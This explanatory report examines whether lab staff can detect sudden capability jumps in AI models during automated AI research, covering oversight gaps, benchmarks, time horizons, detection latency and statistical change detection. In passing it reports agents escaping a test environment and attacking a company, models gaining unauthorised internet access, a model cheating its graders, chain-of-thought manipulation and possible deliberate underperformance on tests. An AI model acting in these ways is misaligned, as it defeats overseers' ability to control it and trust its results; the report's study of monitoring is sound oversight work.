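# Can human monitors catch sudden capability jumps during automated AI research?

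## Automated AI research and the people watching it

In automated AI research, AI agents do much of the research and development work, such as writing code, running experiments and reading results. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, and work through many steps without a person prompting each one. By late 2026, the leading laboratories use agents throughout the development of their next models. Human staff follow this process through test scores, training metrics and alerts. It is unclear whether they could notice a sudden change in what the models can do, or act before the change mattered.

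Human monitors may miss sudden capability jumps because AI research is speeding up and the methods for tracking models are becoming less reliable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Laboratories also check what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that they can rely on this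 less and less. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) gives his reasons, which are that newer models can manipulate that text and sometimes finish complex tasks without producing any. OpenAI had by then paused some training, after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

### How a laboratory builds a model

A new model starts as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that have not yet been set to useful values. During pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Engineers track those errors as the pretraining loss. A lower loss means better prediction, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a better ability to compress the information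 in text.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. At this stage models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, as Kaplan points out, so a capability that first appears during reinforcement learning does not show up on the pretraining loss curve.

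Both stages can run for weeks or months. During training, the program saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model that staff can load and test. The tests include benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of problems, and trials of dangerous skills such as hacking. Staff usually start using a model before its public release, so it may be helping to build its successor while few outsiders have seen it. When Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, the American and British government institutes tested models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking those that companies ran internally.

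### How much of the work agents now do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work behind a frontier model into engineering (code, infrastructure and the supervision of training) and research. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, divides it into six phases: decide what to work on, design, build, run, analyze, communicate. OpenAI used these phases to classify its own agents' output in *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of automation inside the company, and found growth in every phase between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure remained the largest category, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

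In one of the growing categories, agents launch, monitor and debug training runs, so some of the monitoring has already passed from people to machines. 龙玥's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* uses OpenAI's charts to put the increase in this category at about 133,000 tokens (fragments of text) per researcher per day, compared with an increase of about 198,000 for code.

OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As of mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour; before June, agent-workdays had totalled fewer than human ones. OpenAI counted the hours agents ran, not what they produced, so Kahn's description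 of this as three days of research output is too generous. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. They also set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

Anthropic's figures use a different unit, the research task. As of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1% in March, and at least collaborates on more than 90%. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that none of the work measured was fully autonomous, and that about 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time.

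IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26%. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude grader rated it on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. AI therefore largely produced the best public estimate of how far AI has taken over the research. The estimate could still be right, but an error in Claude's judgement of such tasks would directly affect it.

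Clymer and colleagues thought in 2025 that growing automation was unlikely to catch developers off guard, provided they tracked indicators such as the volume of AI-written code and reports from technical staff. A rise from 1% to 26% in about five months is a hard test of that view. Anthropic did notice the rise, which supports their view, but it is easier to see automation spreading than to see what new capabilities the resulting models have.

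### Who watches, and what they see

The researchers responsible for a training run are closest to it and have its loss curve, reinforcement learning scores, logs and early checkpoint tests. Watching a large run involves many rules of thumb and improvised fixes, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found only limited data on how well AI systems help with this work. On-call engineers respond to alerts at night, but their screens mostly show whether machines and jobs are running properly and may not reveal that a model has become much more capable.

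Safety teams test for dangerous capabilities and review what agents have done. Anthropic screens every action its agents take before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews completed work and, IT之家 reports, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer. The flags are for conduct rather than capability, but they show how much sorting happens before a person reads anything.

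Risk officers, the staff who judge whether a model needs stronger safeguards, work mainly from summaries. According to a review by METR (2026), Anthropic relied on internal suites of research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff about their use of the models for its February 2026 risk report. METR did not think this evidence adequately supported the report's conclusion, because the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and because Anthropic overlooked the chance that research might speed up substantially before it became fully automated. The last criticism is the most important here, since a company that treats full automation as its warning sign could miss the acceleration that comes earlier.

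Outside evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them, and the public sees even less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk staff.

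### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define terms for what can go wrong in this arrangement. A person has oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight the process needs, and the oversight gap is that demand minus the oversight people actually achieve. Oversight capacity consists of expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. It differs from achieved oversight because a company may have the capacity and still skip the review, either because it costs money or because nobody bothers.

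Automation could shrink the gap. When agents take over routine coding, researchers have more time to supervise, although they may well spend it making models more capable instead. Agents also leave extensive logs and can be kept under continuous monitoring that no human workforce would accept. They could build better oversight tools or eventually make fewer mistakes than people.

Automating AI research could also widen the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight available. More oversight is needed when agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour, when they make errors or exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and when faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Meanwhile, less oversight may be available. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain lose the detailed knowledge of the code that lets a person sense that something is wrong.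 The results may involve mathematics that nobody on the team understands, and hurried people check less carefully.

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues had too little data to say whether automation would widen or narrow the oversight gap. For example, it was unclear how often human reviewers missed errors introduced by AI. What the laboratories have published since suggests a wider gap. Agent hours at OpenAI overtook human hours within months of the paper. The paper also lists chains of thought among the records that make an agent's work easier to audit than a person's, but Pachocki now trusts them less than he did. On the other hand, Anthropic screens every agent action, continuously and on a scale that human reviewers could never manage. How much this narrows the gap depends on how far one trusts an automated monitor to replace a person who understands the work.

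### Steps and changes of pace

A capability jump is a change in what models can do that is clearly larger or faster than the recent trend predicts. It counts as a jump whatever the cause, which might be a bigger training run, a better algorithm, or something the agents found.

A step occurs when one new model or checkpoint scores well above the trend. For example, a laboratory's capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, might rise by about a point a month for a year before a new checkpoint scores six points above the last. Claude Mythos Preview looked like a step on Anthropic's internal index in 2026, though it was debatable how large the step was and how much of it came from the model's greater size.

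In a change of pace, the trend itself becomes steeper and no single model stands out. Epoch AI found an example in its own Capabilities Index, where the best score grew about 90% faster over two years than over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, also accelerated, but by 40% and starting in October 2024. Even in hindsight, two respectable measures differ by six months on when the pace changed.

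### From the change to the response

Between a capability jump and any useful response lies a chain of seven links:

1. Change: a model, or a new way of using one, becomes capable of something the trend did not predict.
2. Measurement: a person or a program runs a test that the change can affect.
3. Statistical signal: the results depart from the trend by more than chance would readily explain.
4. Notice: a person sees the signal.
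5. Diagnosis: someone works out that the models have really changed, and that the cause is not, say, a faulty test.
6. Escalation: the concern reaches a person with the authority to act.
7. Action: that person restricts the model, pauses the run or tightens the safeguards.

Detection latency, the time from when a change happens to when a responsible person has recognised and diagnosed it, can be long. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One case dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. This was a lapse in conduct rather than a capability jump, but the record had existed all along and nobody had looked at it in the right way.

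The response window is the time after a change during which action can still prevent the harm. Total latency, the sum of all the stages from change to action, has to fit inside it. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a laboratory runs its tests once a week, so a change waits 3.5 days on average for its first measurement. A rule that requires two high readings in a row adds 7 days. Noticing the result on a dashboard takes 1 day, diagnosis 3, escalation 2 and action 1, for a total of 17.5 days. If the danger lies in giving the model to thousands of internal agents, and the laboratory does this on day 10, the response comes about a week too late even though nobody was especially slow. An alert that cut the time to notice from a day to a minute would still leave about 16.5 days.

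Some responses take too long to prepare after a capability jump, so they have to be in place beforehand. Clymer and colleagues judged that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and they use the term "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures trailing behind fast-changing capabilities. Other responses can be quick once there is evidence. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI moved work on it into more secure research environments. OpenAI does not say when the capability arose, so outsiders cannot tell how long after that the response came.

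The chain breaks if any one link fails. If each of the six links after the change held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 53% of the time.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A test for capability jumps can miss a real jump or raise a false alarm when nothing relevant has changed. How far people should believe an alert depends on the rates of both errors and on the base rate, which is the share of tested checkpoints that contain a real jump. If 10 of 1,000 checkpoints contain a jump, a test that catches 90% of jumps but also goes off for 10% of ordinary checkpoints would produce 9 correct alerts and 99 false alarms.

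| | Capability jump (10 checkpoints) | No relevant change (990 checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit: 9 | False alarm: 99 |
| No alert | Miss: 1 | Correct rejection: 891 |

Only 9 of the test's 108 alerts are real, or one in twelve, even though the test sounds reasonably good. On these numbers, staff who learn from experience that alerts are usually false are right. With 100 jumps among the 1,000 checkpoints, the same test would give 90 hits and 90 false alarms, so half its alerts would be real.

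A stricter threshold would remove many of the false alarms, but also some of the nine hits. The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a capability jump than to spend an afternoon on a false alarm, and on how often jumps happen. Nobody knows that base rate well, because there have been few clear cases and people who study them disagree about the size and date of even those.

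## How a capability change becomes visible in the measurements

Staff can react to a capability jump only if some measurement changes when it happens. AI laboratories rely on six kinds of measurement: pretraining loss, benchmark suites, time horizons, capability indices, unpublished research problems and surveys of their own staff. These take from seconds to weeks to produce a result, and any of them can miss a real change.

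### Pretraining loss

The training program computes the loss at every step, so the curve is up to date within moments. Engineers also compute the loss on text that the model has not trained on, which takes little longer. OpenAI's published loss record, for example, uses the company's own code as this text. Because the loss averages over very many predictions, the curve is very smooth, and a broken run or a better algorithm shows up early.

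Averaging the loss can also hide a new skill. If the skill matters for one prediction in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those predictions by 2 units, the average loss falls by 0.0002, which nobody would notice on a chart. Staff also can't tell from a fall in loss what the model can now do, so they have to test the model both before and after reinforcement learning.

### Benchmark suites

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, describes a suite of automated AI research tasks. Models had to speed up a kernel (a small program that runs on an AI chip) and the training of a language model, forecast a time series, train a simulated four-legged robot and write a compiler. Anthropic expressed the pass marks in hours of skilled human work. It had used the suite to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed these tasks could hardly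 accelerate AI research.

That reasoning stops working once models pass. Mythos Preview cleared the four-hour and eight-hour marks on every task, and the models just before it had already beaten the top human thresholds. The suite was saturated, meaning the best models scored so well that a better one could score only slightly higher. One of Anthropic's hacking benchmarks was also saturated, with Mythos Preview solving all 35 challenges on each of ten attempts.

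Weak elicitation can also hide a capability in one model and then make the next model's result look like a sudden jump. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and much of it depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. On the kernel task, with the standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved a speed-up of 252 times, its successor Opus 4.6 only 190 times, and Mythos Preview 399 times, a dip followed by a doubling. But with an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times, more than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard one.

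Scores can also be too high because a model cheats. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on the suite. In one task it moved the computation out of the part of the program that the grader timed, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the invalid trials and had people check the best scores by hand, which makes the results more trustworthy but slower to obtain.

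Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI systems as typically aware of tests and able to behave better during them. METR also warns that capable models may deliberately underperform on capability tests. If a model did this during a capability jump, the dashboard would show a flat line instead of the rise that staff need to see.

### Time horizons

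To calculate a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It does not measure how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

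METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. Researchers use a small practice set to choose a scaffold, then run the model six times on each task in the main set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review runs that look like cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models.

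Readings have become less precise as models have improved:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from METR's (2026) note on the method's limits, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra's (2026) *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Opus 4.6 interval contains the entire Mythos Preview interval. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, since both models faced largely the same tasks, but no one could tell from the headline figures alone how large the step between them was.

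The cause is a shortage of hard tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. A model that solves most of those fails too few tasks to show where its ability ends, and METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra points out that long tasks are also more likely than shorter ones to have human times that were guessed instead of measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could move an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. The long-run trend is therefore solid, but the reading for the newest model, which a monitor would need to detect a sudden jump, is the weakest.

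In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. More tasks helped, but much research has no answer that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

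*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from capability scores with those OpenAI and Google found on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap is expected, because real work is messier than a test. But the gap means that a laboratory could see a jump in its time horizon without a comparable change in its research, or the reverse.

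### Capability indices

A capability index can survive the saturation of any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, a model with capability C is expected to score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C and D that best fit all known scores. Not every model has to take every benchmark, and the calculation itself is quick once the scores are in.

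The formula also shows why saturation still matters. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73%. For a model four units above the benchmark's difficulty, the same gain raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a change that a few badly written questions could easily conceal.

Anthropic's version of the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Most of these benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has wide error bars. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Benchmark choice also affects claims about pace. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, but all three lean toward programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement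 learning works best. An index made mostly of such tests can show acceleration even if the pace of progress elsewhere has not changed.

### Unpublished research problems

Researchers can also give a model a problem from their own work that they have solved but never published, so the model cannot have read the answer. Outside testers did this with an early snapshot of Mythos Preview. The task had five key insights, of which Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four. Based on people's times on a simplified version, the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find, try and implement Mythos Preview's four insights.

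This test is closer to the question that matters than a kernel speed-up is, and its transcripts showed how the model worked as well as what it scored. The model judged its own ideas poorly and was too confident in its conclusions. But one task with five insights can measure progress only coarsely, and the result is a lower bound because the testers didn't have time to let the model run all the experiments it could have used. They also thought the task was unusually easy to verify. Such problems are scarce, and each loses its value as a test once its solution appears in training data.

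### What staff impressions are worth

Staff see models fail and succeed on real work, so their impressions cover more than any test does. Anthropic gave this evidence more weight as its tests saturated. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research mainly because people had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the respondents.

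When METR reviewed the February survey, it criticized how Anthropic framed the questions and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a small sample, one miscounted answer can affect the result. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In a larger poll about Mythos Preview, technical staff estimated how much more productive it made them than having no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of research had risen less than twofold, because promising ideas also need computing power to test them. It thought that reaching twofold through staff productivity alone would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. METR later estimated the company's pace at roughly double, still well short of the fourfold gain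 the poll might suggest.

In the first weeks of use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions of its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller or different than staff had described. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

People can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and others without. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models they used are long out of date, and METR's 2026 follow-up suggests that newer ones speed developers up considerably. Some developers refused to take part in the follow-up or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the data probably understate the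 gain. Others ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task a poor measure of how much AI helped.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives everyone the same task and access to AI, and randomly varies only the model. In the pilot, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study covers only one task, and each measurement takes many people a working day, so no laboratory could run it on every checkpoint. But it is a much better check on what staff believe than another survey.

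### The sampling delay

The age of a reading depends on how often staff take the measurement and how long each measurement takes. Apart from METR's figure for time horizons, the durations in this table are rough estimates.

| Measurement | When staff take it | Time for one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Every training step | Seconds |
| Benchmark suite | At selected checkpoints | Hours to days, plus checks for cheating |
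| Time horizon | For selected models | At least one to two weeks |
| Capability index | When new benchmark scores arrive | Minutes, after the benchmarks finish |
| Unpublished problem | Occasionally, for major models | Days |
| Staff survey | Around a release | Days, after weeks of use |

Suppose a laboratory tests every I days and needs R days to run and analyze each test. If a capability change is equally likely at any moment between two tests, the wait for the next test averages I/2 days and is at most I days. The result arrives R days later, so the mean delay from change to result is I/2 + R days and the longest is I + R days. If tests start every 28 days and take 5 days, the mean delay is 14 + 5 = 19 days and the longest is 28 + 5 = 33 days.

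Testing every two weeks would cut the mean delay to 12 days and the maximum to 19. Testing every week would cut them to 8.5 and 12 days. Analysis would then account for more than half of the mean delay, so testing even more often would help little unless the analysis also became faster.

Such delays matter more when capability jumps than when it grows steadily. At one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, ordinary progress lengthens the time horizon by 13% in 19 days and by 23% in 33, which staff can plan for. After a sudden jump, they spend the whole delay working with a model whose new abilities nobody has measured. The formula also gives a best case, because it assumes that the first test after the change can detect it. If the test is saturated, the delay lasts until somebody builds a harder one.

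The public learns of a capability change even later. METR published its time horizon for Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, 73 days after Anthropic had made an early version available to its staff. On September 23, METR recorded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and it published this 47 days later (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found it plausible that Anthropic's models from 113 days earlier (July 15) had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These delays apply to people who rely on published results, but METR could have told Anthropic all of this much earlier.

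### Jumps that come from the metric

A chart can show a jump that did not happen in the model. A dispute over this began in 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, collected tasks, such as arithmetic, on which small models scored near chance and sufficiently large ones suddenly did well. The paper called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

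Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring produced most of the jumps. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

| Each digit right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
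|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Steady progress on digits looks like nothing for a long time and then like a breakthrough. With partial credit, the same models improve smoothly.

Schaeffer and his colleagues make the stronger case about forecasting, since a score with partial credit would have given warning. But the jumps still matter. An attack on a computer network that needs ten steps fails if any one of them fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the network's owner. A rise in that score from 11% to 60% is a large change in what the model can do for an attacker, even if each step improved gradually. A laboratory needs the partial-credit score to anticipate such a change and the all-or-nothing score to know when it has happened.

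The choice of scale matters for time horizons too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A burst of progress on the usual chart may only mean that models were crossing the flat stretch. A jump is more believable when it appears on several tests that are scored in different ways, and Mythos Preview is the best public case for trying this check.

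### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic reports that it saw "early indications" during training that the model would have very strong general capabilities, but doesn't say which measurements they came from. The company was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. An early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026. Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic announced the model and published the test results, but gave only a small number of partners access because of the model's hacking skills.

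The measured gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 varied widely across tests. The AI research suite was saturated, and METR's time horizons for the two models overlapped. The clearest evidence came from harder and more realistic work. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test built from the same flaws. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Epoch AI later combined cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

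Even an accurate measurement of one checkpoint can be out of date within weeks. Epoch AI also found that the version released to partners in April was much stronger than an early internal one. METR's time horizon is labeled "early" too, so its figure of 16 hours may understate the capability of the model that Anthropic released.

To test whether the trend had changed, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its capability index before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The highest ratio comes from placing the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, which leaves only two models on the later line, so its slope depends almost entirely on the newest model's score. Anthropic also refitted the index using only the data available at each past release, to check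 whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It still concluded that the trajectory had bent upward, though the size of the change varied a lot with the method.

Anthropic said the gains came from advances that human researchers made without significant help from AI. It based this on interviews with the people involved and kept the details secret, so outsiders have to take most of it on trust. It also pointed out that the bend in the curve reflected the work that had gone into building Mythos Preview. Any speedup in research from the model itself could only appear in its successors, and the same delay applies to any measurement of this kind.

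The next few models did not settle the matter. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line. At the end of May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. Both results would be expected if Mythos Preview was a single step, perhaps because it belonged to a larger class of model than the Opus line. A forecast for May that extrapolated the steepest slope in April would have been much too high.

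By the autumn there were more data, which a single jump could not explain, and METR's November assessment rejected a jump alone as the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit quite well. This is one reader's fit to a chart with few points, but it agrees with the other evidence. Mythos Preview was very probably a real jump, because it stood out on browser attacks, network simulations and an unpublished research problem, which have little in common. The pace of improvement probably changed too, but in April nobody could have distinguished a jump from a change of pace using the index alone.

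## How many readings it takes to tell a jump from noise

In April 2026, Anthropic's capability index had too few readings to tell a jump from a change in the rate of progress. Statisticians have studied how many readings are enough since the 1920s, when factories began to chart samples from their production lines. They call the field quickest change detection. Readings arrive one at a time, and at some unknown moment the process that produces them changes. After each reading, a rule determines whether to raise an alert or wait for the next one. A stricter rule produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change, and the theory gives the shortest delay possible for a given rate of false alarms.

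### A limit on single readings

Walter Shewhart, a physicist working on quality control for the Bell telephone companies, introduced the simplest rule in 1924. Engineers estimate the usual level of the readings and the readings' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter. They then investigate any reading more than three standard deviations above or below the usual level. People watching for capability jumps care mainly about rises, so they need only the upper limit. If the scatter follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution, an ordinary reading exceeds that limit with probability 0.00135, or about once in 741 readings.

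AI scores rise even when nothing unusual happens, so each reading has to be measured against a trend line. Suppose an index has risen by one point a month, with a standard deviation of 2 points around the trend. The last checkpoint was exactly on the trend, and a new one a month later scores six points higher. That is five points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the trend, so Shewhart's rule, which has a limit of three standard deviations, gives no alert. If the models really have moved up by that much, each new reading has a 31% chance of crossing the limit, and the first alert takes about three readings on average. For a jump of one standard deviation, the chance is 2.3% and the average wait is 44 readings.

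### Adding up small rises

Shewhart's rule judges every reading alone, so ten slightly high readings in a row count for nothing. E. S. Page, a British statistician, dealt with this in 1954 by adding readings up, in a method now known as CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). Staff first convert each reading to z_t, its distance from the normal level in standard deviations. They then keep a running total:

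S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The total, S_t, starts at 0 and triggers an alert when it exceeds a threshold h. An allowance k, usually half the shift that staff want to catch, is subtracted from every reading, so ordinary readings lower the total. The total cannot fall below zero, because a long run of low readings would then build up a deficit that a real rise would first have to cancel.

With the usual settings, k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten invented readings after a step of one standard deviation might look like this:

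| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_t | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| S_t | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

The alert comes at the tenth reading, which is close to the average for a step of this size, although no single reading reached Shewhart's limit. The next table gives the average number of readings each rule needs and converts the CUSUM figures into days for three testing schedules. A change falls on average halfway between two tests, so a rule that needs N readings takes N − ½ test intervals, plus the time to run and analyze the last test.

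| Size of step (standard deviations) | Shewhart, readings | CUSUM, readings | CUSUM, daily tests | CUSUM, weekly tests | CUSUM, tests every 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 161 | 38 | 38 days | 263 days | 1,050 days |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10 days | 69 days | 277 days |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4 days | 25 days | 98 days |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2 days | 14 days | 58 days |

The CUSUM column agrees with the table in Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control*. That table gives 465 readings between false alarms for a chart that watches for falls as well as rises. A chart that watches only for rises has half as many false alarms, or one in about 930 readings. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives nearly the same values and works for other settings too:

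N ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166,

where δ is the size of the step in standard deviations. It yields 10.3 readings for a step of one and 2.4 for a step of three.

For a large step, Shewhart's limit is slightly faster than CUSUM and much easier to explain to the person on duty. CUSUM is faster for small steps. Many laboratories could run both on the same readings. But neither rule detects a step quickly when tests are infrequent. If a laboratory tests every 28 days and each test takes 5 days, the mean delay is 19 days when one reading is enough to detect the step. With CUSUM, the mean delay is 63 days for a step of three standard deviations and about nine months for a step of one.

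### What fewer false alarms cost

In 1971 Gary Lorden, an American mathematician, worked out the best possible exchange between false alarms and delay. Let γ be the average number of readings between false alarms that a laboratory insists on. When γ is large, no rule can bring the average delay, in the worst case, much below

ln γ / I

readings. Here I is the average evidence that one reading provides about the change (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before it). For normal readings that shift by δ standard deviations, I equals δ²/2, so the delay grows like 2 ln γ / δ². Lorden also showed that CUSUM, tuned to the right shift, reaches this bound as γ grows.

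Because the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6 readings, for a step of one standard deviation, and half a reading for a step of three. The delay in days depends on the testing schedule. A laboratory that tests every 28 days with h = 5 would see one false alarm per chart in about 71 years, which is far stricter than it needs. By Siegmund's approximation, h = 2 would give one every three years and cut the delay for a step of one standard deviation from 277 days to about 110.

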